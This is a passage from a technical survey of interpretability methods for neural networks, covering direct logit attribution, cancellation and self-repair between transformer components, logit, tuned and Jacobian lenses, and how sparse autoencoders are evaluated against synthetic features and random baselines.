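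Researchers still use randomisation tests, but take more care over how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers of its networks but leaves out SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, because of criticism by Binder and colleagues. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of random noise get close to the best possible SSIM score on the test, because the map made before randomisation is unrelated to the one made afterwards. A method that fills each map with fresh random numbers, then adjusts one pixel to correct the total, could therefore pass both the completeness check and the randomisation test.

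## Splitting a language model's output into contributions from its parts

Attribution methods have to choose how to divide an output among pixels or words. Direct logit attribution seems to avoid this choice, because a transformer adds its parts' outputs together. But the contributions may still not be causal effects. Removing a head that contributed 2 logits, for example, might not lower the logit by 2.

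### Freezing the scale

The final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the parts' outputs $c_j$. Many models then apply RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its typical size $s(r)$ (the root mean square of its coordinates) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. With $G$ for the diagonal matrix of these constants and $u_y$ for the model's vector for token $y$, the logit is

$$\text{logit}(y) = \frac{u_y \cdot G r}{s(r)} = \sum_j \frac{u_y \cdot G c_j}{s(r)}$$

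This is the earlier formula with $w_y = G u_y / s(r)$, where the scale $s(r)$ is fixed at its value from the original run. But removing a part usually changes $s(r)$, and so changes every other part's term.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this means for a head with no other parts after it. Suppose the head contributes $a$, and removing it changes the scale from $s$ to $s'$. The logit then changes by

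$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{s}{s'}\,a$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, removing it lowers the logit by 0.5 as long as the scale stays the same. If the stream shrinks so that $s/s'$ is 1.02, the remaining contributions grow by 2%, and the logit falls by only 0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on last-layer heads in the open model Pythia-160M. They looked at the 2% of tokens where one head's contribution was largest. Replacing that head's output with its output on other text shrank the stream on 91% of these tokens, and setting it to zero shrank the stream on all of them. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the logit even though the head's contribution was positive.

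### When later heads respond

The difference can be much larger when other heads come afterwards. Suppose head A contributes 3 to a logit, a later head B contributes −2, and everything else contributes 0. The logit is 1. Here are three models that fit this description, with the scale held fixed:

| How the later heads behave | A's term | B's term | Logit | Logit without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always writes −2 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
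| B reads A's output and cancels two thirds of it | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| B always writes −2, and head C writes 3 only if A writes nothing | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 3, by 1 or not at all, depending on the model. Direct logit attribution gives the same result for all three models. Its terms always add up to the logit, but the effects of removal generally don't. In the model where B cancels part of A's output, the logit is 1. Removing A alone lowers it by 1 and removing B alone raises it by 2, so the contributions measured by removal are 1 and -2, which add up to -1.

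A's term of 3 is still a causal effect. *The Hydra Effect* shows that a part's term equals the change in the logit when we zero the part's output in the final sum and hold all other parts, and the scale, at their original values. This is called the direct effect in causal inference. The total effect also includes the effect of any resulting changes in the other parts, and it is usually what people mean when they ask what would happen without a head.

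Direct terms can also understate a component's effect. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, had large total effects, although these layers had almost no direct effect. An early head may write something that supports the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that no linear reading of the residual stream can detect such a contribution at the point where the head makes it.

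### Erasure in a small model and in larger ones

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case of one head's output being cancelled by others, in a four-layer language model called GELU-4L. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the residual stream $a$ at later points:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

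A ratio of 1 means that all of $b$ is still in the stream, and 0 means that the stream has no component left in $b$'s direction. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 (counting from 0) reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of L0H2's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the values these heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So most of the erasure was a response to L0H2's output, not a coincidence.

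In a logit split, erasure appears as large entries that mostly cancel. Janiak and colleagues took 30 texts and split the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. L0H2's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the six erasing heads. For each logit that L0H2 seemed to add, they took away about 0.6. (This counts only the part of their output that depends on L0H2, so it doesn't describe everything they do.)

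Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts to make direct logit attribution misleading. They looked for tokens that L0H2's output happens to favour, such as "bottom", and wrote sentences that the model would complete with them. After "either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution gave L0H2 a large score for this preference. The score didn't change when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, whereas the other top-scoring heads lost much of their scores in the same test.

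L0H2 therefore wasn't using the sentence to choose "bottom". That alone doesn't rule out an effect on the logit, because a head could push towards "bottom" in every sentence. The erasure measurements provide the evidence that its push mostly disappears.

All of this concerns one head in one small model, but there is evidence of cancellation in larger models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. If both layers' outputs were equally long, the later one would remove about a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features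 and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) offer a more mundane explanation. Most of these models have MLP neurons with gates, and a closed gate still passes a small negative signal. As a result, the next MLP layer subtracts on average 15% to 46% of any direction it reads, whether or not the previous layer wrote it. When they trained one Qwen model further while gradually removing the negative signal, its average cosine rose from −0.18 to 0.02. The same training without this change left it at −0.17.

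The more mundane explanation may be the more troubling one for direct logit attribution, because it means that later layers partly cancel most contributions, including those that there is no reason to suppress. Shrinking every contribution by the same factor would not fix this. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the effect varies widely between individual directions, and that the next MLP layer amplifies a fifth to a third of them.

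These two studies compare whole outputs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) instead splits the logit itself in 18 models and finds that the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net. At that median, some parts add 8 and others subtract 7 for every 1 of net logit. A prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels when measured against the sum of all contributions regardless of sign, but on dozens when measured against the net.

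Both counts come from the same exact sum, so the sum can't show which is more useful. Oskin also tested small sets of parts by intervention. In a model built like GPT-2 small, the model still predicted the same token when Oskin kept eight parts at the position of the prediction and zeroed all the others there. Keeping eight random parts instead never produced the same token in 115 predictions. This supports the smaller count for that position, though the test left everything at earlier positions intact.

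### Self-repair

People often ablate a part to check whether its direct term is right. *The Hydra Effect* reports this check for each layer of Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. The expected drop was at least as large as that contribution, since removing a layer might also break later ones. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logits.

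Rushing and Nanda measure this effect, called self-repair, as the difference between a head's contribution to a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in many models, but it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation. The change in scale alone made up for about 30% of a head's contribution on average, which they treat as a rough figure.

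When part of a language model is removed, later parts can seem to repair the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these later parts were already opposing the removed part's effect. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and varied the strength of the neurons that carried much of the answer. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to that strength, and 52 of these counteracted it.

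Head B does the same thing if it cancels two thirds of A's output. It writes −2 when A writes 3, −1 when A writes 1.5, and 0 when A writes nothing, so nothing in B switches on when A disappears. A backup like head C would instead stay at 0 until A's output was gone or nearly gone.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to the change in scale, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its value for the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. The choice of replacement can also change an ablation's result when one component responds to another. If A adds 3 to the logit and B cancels two thirds of A's output, zeroing A lowers the logit by 1. Replacing A's output with −3, taken from a sentence with the opposite answer, makes B write 2, so the logit falls by 2.

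Opposition may not explain all self-repair. On the task where GPT-2 small picks a recipient such as Mary, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair after removing the three main heads to two heads that normally lower the answer's score. Other heads act as backups, and ablating one head at a time largely misses them, which is the overdetermination problem again. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one, the ranking barely distinguished eight known backups from the rest (an AUROC of 0.60). Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. Ahmad and colleagues argue that even the backup behaviour on this task is a release of existing opposition, but only seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule.

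Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use an exact equation to account for self-repair on the same task. They removed heads that supported the right name and split the loss into four terms:

$$\text{loss} = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the removed contribution, $R$ is the reduction in opposition from known suppressing heads, and $B$ is the net change in all other parts' contributions. $N$ is the effect of the changed scale. In practice, $N$ is calculated as the remainder after the other terms, so the equation balances by definition.

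For $D = 0.5$, the logit margin in favor of the right name rose by 0.05 in Pythia-410M after the removal but fell by 0.38 in Pythia-12B. So even on the same task, the size of a direct contribution is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it from a different model.

The balanced equation can also understate how much the other parts helped. In a related test on Pythia-12B, the attention heads included in $B$ contributed a net 0.07 logits more after the removal, but when Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. The 0.07 includes heads whose contributions moved the other way and leaves out the responding heads' effects through later parts.

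It would be wrong to treat either the direct term or the ablation effect as the true importance of a head. Someone who wants to know which parts wrote the final prediction should use direct terms. Someone who plans to delete a head should measure the effect of deleting it, preferably with likely backups deleted too, because its direct term may be far off. (Relevance scores in VMamba were similarly poor guides to large interventions.)

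### Why any lens adds up

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, so it assumes that both represent words in the same way. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to avoid this assumption. It first translates the residual stream $h_k$ after layer $k$ with a matrix $A_k$ and a vector $b_k$ for that layer. Barez and colleagues give the formula as

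$$\text{logits}_k = W_U(A_k h_k + b_k)$$

where $W_U$ contains the vectors for all the tokens. Training adjusts $A_k$ and $b_k$ until the lens's predictions are as close as possible to the model's final predictions.

It is tempting to treat the change in a lens's reading from one layer to the next as that layer's contribution. These changes always add up. If $L_k$ is the reading for some token at layer $k$, and $n$ is the last layer, then

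$$L_n = L_0 + (L_1 - L_0) + (L_2 - L_1) + \dots + (L_n - L_{n-1})$$

Every reading before the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel. The total is correct for any lens that agrees with the model at the last layer. Here are two made-up lenses for a logit of 3.0:

| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 2.2 = 2.5 |
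| Lens B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.5 |

Lens A attributes most of the prediction to the last layer, while lens B attributes most of it to the first. Both sets of contributions add up to the model's output, but they would still do so if the lenses' readings at the middle layers were replaced with random numbers.

If the logit lens uses the final normalization scale at every layer, the change in a token's reading from one layer to the next is exactly that layer's direct contribution. But the usual version recalculates the scale at each layer, so the reading can change even when the layer adds nothing to the token's unscaled score. For example, if the unscaled score stays at 4 while the scale it is divided by grows from 2 to 4, the reading falls from 2 to 1.

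### When lens readings hold up

Real lenses can disagree about as much as the made-up ones. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes a pattern that turns "best" into "worst". With the logit lens, the parts responsible appear only in layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. With a tuned lens, they appear six layers sooner. The tuned lens also decodes the middle layers with 30–36% accuracy, compared with 5–8% for the logit lens.

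That is a good reason to distrust the logit lens in the middle layers, but the tuned lens may show some concepts too early. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that a lens trained to predict the final layer learns which concepts usually end up there, so it may show ones that later layers have yet to compute. Some of the six-layer difference could therefore come from these predictions.

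*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, very common words make up most of the top predictions under the tuned lens but a minority under the logit lens. The logit lens is known to be unreliable in these layers. But a tuned lens would also learn to guess common words whenever the activations contained little useful information, so the result is hard to interpret without further tests.

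Researchers can test a lens better when they know the right answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from a random process with known next-token probabilities. Tuned lens readings from middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. If we judged the lens by its match to the final output, we would count this difference as an error.

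The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an analysis of yes-or-no questions and found little difference, though it used only one random seed.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to avoid forecasting. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a tiny change in a middle layer would affect the final layer, at the current token and all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

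$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{k,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then applies the model's output step to $J_k h_k$. Including later tokens helps the lens find concepts that the model will use soon but not in the next token. For example, after the name "Michael Jordan", the residual stream may contain "basketball" even though it is unlikely to be the next word.

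The results so far are mixed. The Anthropic researchers describe the readings in roughly the first third of the model as noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and according to the review, some false positives are likely elsewhere. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the method may not work well on small, old models.

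The best evidence for the method's readings comes from experiments that change them. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model presumably has to identify France first. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the intermediate concept for another one in the middle layers, the model's answer changed. In those layers, this worked better than swapping the answer itself. According to the review, this is hard to explain unless the model was using the intermediate concept. In the review's own test with a Qwen model, however, both swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

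## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations well

A logit split uses the heads and layers defined by the model's architecture, whereas an SAE learns its parts, called latents, in training. Researchers hope that these latents match the features the model uses, where a feature is a direction in the activations that stands for some concept. High explained variance shows only that the latents can rebuild the activations. The argument that they also match the model's features relies on sparsity, the constraint that an SAE can use only a few latents at a time.

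### What training rewards

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard design. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list $z$ of latent values, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation:

$$z = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on latent activity:

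$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks the rest. If a single latent should be 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is lowest when the latent is 2.5.

TopK SAEs avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, and training requires the smaller ones to reconstruct the activation on their own.

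All these designs assume that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active on any input. Each activation is then a sum of a few feature directions. An SAE that has learned the wrong directions should need many latents to reconstruct that sum, so it should reconstruct badly when the number of active latents is tightly limited.

### When a sparse code is unique

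Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this argument is valid. The conditions use the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active latents each. To prove this, suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two such codes for the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, where $D$ is the dictionary. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and no set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly dependent, so the difference must be zero.

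For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3. Codes are unique when one latent is active, but not when two are. For instance, (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first plus the third.

This result assumes that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the spark condition is still sufficient if the data include enough varied examples. Any dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes must then be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The proof uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ features, which is 4,050 for 10 features with 2 active and about $10^{105}$ for 3,200 features with 20 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse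 representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the recovered dictionary is close to the true one.

These theorems support the argument for SAEs only when the reconstruction is exact or nearly so. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that the features of a TopK SAE are unique if it has exactly the right sparsity and no reconstruction error. Real SAEs often miss a tenth or more of the variance. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and that the usual encoder, which is nearly linear, is probably too simple to find the codes the theorems describe. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can recover the true features under extreme sparsity, where almost no input contains more than one of them, but language models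 are probably far from this case.

Sparsity isn't sufficient without a limit on the dictionary's size, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, but its dictionary would be as uninformative as a list of the coordinates.

### Loss recovered

Explained variance weights errors in every direction equally, but later layers may be more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has a variance of 99, another has a variance of 1, and the model uses only the second. An SAE that copies only the first explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information the model uses.

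Researchers therefore also compute the share of the model's loss that the reconstruction recovers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 12, the score is 8.8 / 9 = 97.8%.

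The score is so high mainly because a loss of 12 is very poor. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of only 10.8. An SAE that raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 would still recover 89%, even though the model's typical probability for the correct token (its geometric mean) would have fallen by 63%.

The score also depends on what replaces the activation. *VASAE* (2026) uses zeros, as in the formula, while *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation. If replacing the activation with its average gave a loss of 7, the SAE in the example would recover 95% instead of 97.8%, more than doubling the unrecovered share.

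The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the zero standard. But with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Gao and colleagues prefer this second measure. It makes even a small rise in loss look like a huge step back, because reducing the loss a little takes a large increase in computing power.

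### Errors that matter more than their size

In 2024 Gurnee reported that an SAE's errors disturb a model more than random errors of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the experiment, which replaces an activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the activation. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions significantly more than the random point did. If training had left out only unimportant details, the reconstruction might have changed the predictions less.

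This comparison may be unfair to the SAE because the random points may disturb the model too little. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is presumably more sensitive to the directions with more variation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* therefore added two fairer comparisons, one that mixed in random vectors with the same covariance as real activations and one that mixed in other real activations. These generally disturbed the model by an amount closer to the SAE's, and in layer 6 the covariance-matched mixture had nearly the same effect. In other layers the gap varied considerably.

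Other evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the reconstructions are not especially strange inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded when the model responded most sharply. This happened after about 41 steps on average when the target was a real activation or its SAE reconstruction, and after 52 when the target was random. Real activations and reconstructions still differed slightly but systematically.

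So SAE errors are probably less peculiar than they first appeared, but they lie in directions that affect the model's behavior. Even when an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the remaining 10% matters. Marks and colleagues also found that removing the error terms disrupted their model.

### Known features that SAEs miss

The most direct way to test whether good reconstruction means correct features is to build data from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026, since revised). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions on average. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some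 latent's direction was above 0.8.

In a version of the data where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. The task was solvable, since TopK found 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so recovering the rest would add little to explained variance. Even so, the roughly fivefold difference in recovery made no visible difference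 to explained variance.

The artificial data may be unusually hard to decode. With 20 active directions in only 100 dimensions, dozens of inactive features will often overlap with an activation as much as an active one does. The features were also independent, unlike concepts in language, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations should only make the task harder.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

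No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed activations very well without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more flexible encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Such an encoder can improve the reconstruction while leaving the dictionary wrong, which complicates the criticism that ordinary encoders are too simple.

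Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking:

| Design, with 20 active latents | Explained variance | Average similarity of each true feature to its closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here the SAEs that reconstructed better also had better features, and Matryoshka did worst on both measures. The two groups scored recovery differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with one feature and averaged over the pairs, so features without a latent didn't lower the score, whereas an average over all true features includes them. It isn't clear that this difference could reverse the ranking. For now, explained variance may be a reasonable guide for choosing among some designs and a bad one for others. A high value doesn't mean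 that most features are correct in either study.

### When the wrong features cost less

When features form a hierarchy, training can favour a wrong dictionary even when the right one is available. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example of what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. An SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent should also activate on "lion", but it may not.

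This follows from the training loss. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. The correct dictionary uses both latents at a value of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. In another dictionary, the "lion" latent points halfway between the two directions. This dictionary uses only that latent, at a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss. In a TopK SAE, the second dictionary's advantage is instead that it uses one fewer of the $k$ allowed latents. Anyone who relies on the general latent to find words starting with L will miss "lion" and cannot detect the omission from the reconstruction error.

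Allowing too few active latents can also make the right direction reconstruct worse than a wrong one. Suppose half of the inputs contain feature A alone, the other half contain A and B together, and the SAE can use only one latent for them. A latent that points exactly at A leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The lowest possible error is 0.19, from a latent tilted about 32° towards B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in an earlier paper (2025) that the wrong number of active latents leads to wrong features. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so people usually train SAEs with several different limits. Choosing the limit with the best reconstruction doesn't help, because a looser limit always makes reconstruction easier.

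Neither problem can explain the failures on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the features had no hierarchy and the SAEs had the correct limit. Those SAEs reconstructed the data in other ways.

### Dictionaries that hardly learn

Real language models offer no list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE scores when part of it can't learn. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three baselines:

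- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only its thresholds and the latents' directions.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They measured explained variance and ran three other tests. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. The probing test measured the accuracy of SAE probes with one or five latents on tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The editing test copied some latent values from one input to another. After a successful edit with values from "Tokyo", the model outputs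 Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, apart from interpretability:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
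| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored slightly lower. Some latents from partly random SAEs had abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. About 30% of latents still scored above 0.7 with the encoder frozen.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they rely on different baselines for different tests, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In probing, they compare the frozen decoder's 0.69 with 0.72 for trained SAEs. In editing, they compare the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 with 0.72. Across all layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

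The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that the baselines came close to them there.

Reconstruction separates the fully frozen baselines from the trained SAE more clearly than any other test. The frozen decoder explains 0.57 of the variance and the trained SAE 0.85. With JumpReLU, the fully frozen baselines did somewhat better, at about 0.6. On Llama with BatchTopK, both fully frozen baselines scored about 0.43, against 0.81 for the trained SAE. These results support trusting the check, at least as a way to tell learned directions from random ones. But the scores need a baseline,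 because an explained variance of 0.57 can look like partial success even though random directions can achieve it.

### How frozen is soft-frozen?

The soft-frozen baseline comes closest to the trained SAEs overall, so how much this baseline can learn matters. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed range of any random starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, so the latents can't line up with arbitrary features.

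Latents can still move a long way towards features, though. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by about 37°. If a feature is perpendicular to that starting direction, the latent can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.1. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 could carry a good deal of information about a feature, so calling this dictionary random is misleading.

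A tighter limit weakens the objection. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows similarities of up to about 0.3 with a perpendicular feature, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores seem to depend little on how far the directions have moved.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn lazily. Early in training, when explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, most latents were still near their starting directions. They seem to move away later, though. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained smaller SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and found that the median cosine between a latent and its starting direction had fallen to 0.23 by the end of training.

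Noël also tested the soft-frozen baseline by switching off single latents and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For activation changes of the same size, trained latents had about 2.1 times the effect of untrained ones, but only about 1.2 times that of soft-frozen ones. In a more closely matched comparison, trained latents had 1.11 times the effect of soft-frozen latents with a limit of 0.8, though the interval included 1, and 1.36 times the effect of those with a limit of 0.9. Trained directions seem to have some advantage, but most of the effect comes from learning when a latent should be active.

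These SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, so longer training might have widened the gap between trained and soft-frozen SAEs. The difference in explained variance grew from 0 to 0.08 during training, but the difference in causal effect didn't clearly grow.

Small gaps are hard to interpret because the tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the suite that includes several of these tests. Two of its metrics, neither in the table above, failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

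Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and they say they don't reject SAEs in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test. This recommendation seems right, and their results support it better than they support the claim that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

### SAEs on networks that never learned

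The frozen baselines randomize part of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained token vectors, and others randomized those too. A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model's input did not identify the token.

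In many cases, especially in the larger models, the SAEs for random and trained networks had similar explained variance and interpretability scores. The control was much worse, with interpretability close to chance. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very poorly whether or not an SAE replaces its activations.

In random networks, most latents were active on only one token or a few. One, for example, responded to "Stark" in the names of a city, a lighting company and Tony Stark. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens and often had a more abstract meaning, such as economic development. The standard scores mostly did not show this difference, but a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens did.

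A latent for "Stark" in a random network correctly describes something in the activations. The input text already has a sparse structure, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and random layers may preserve much of it. But a good score can't show that the model learned the feature or uses it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they mention earlier chess experiments where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models. Random networks may therefore be a harder control to beat in language than in other domains.

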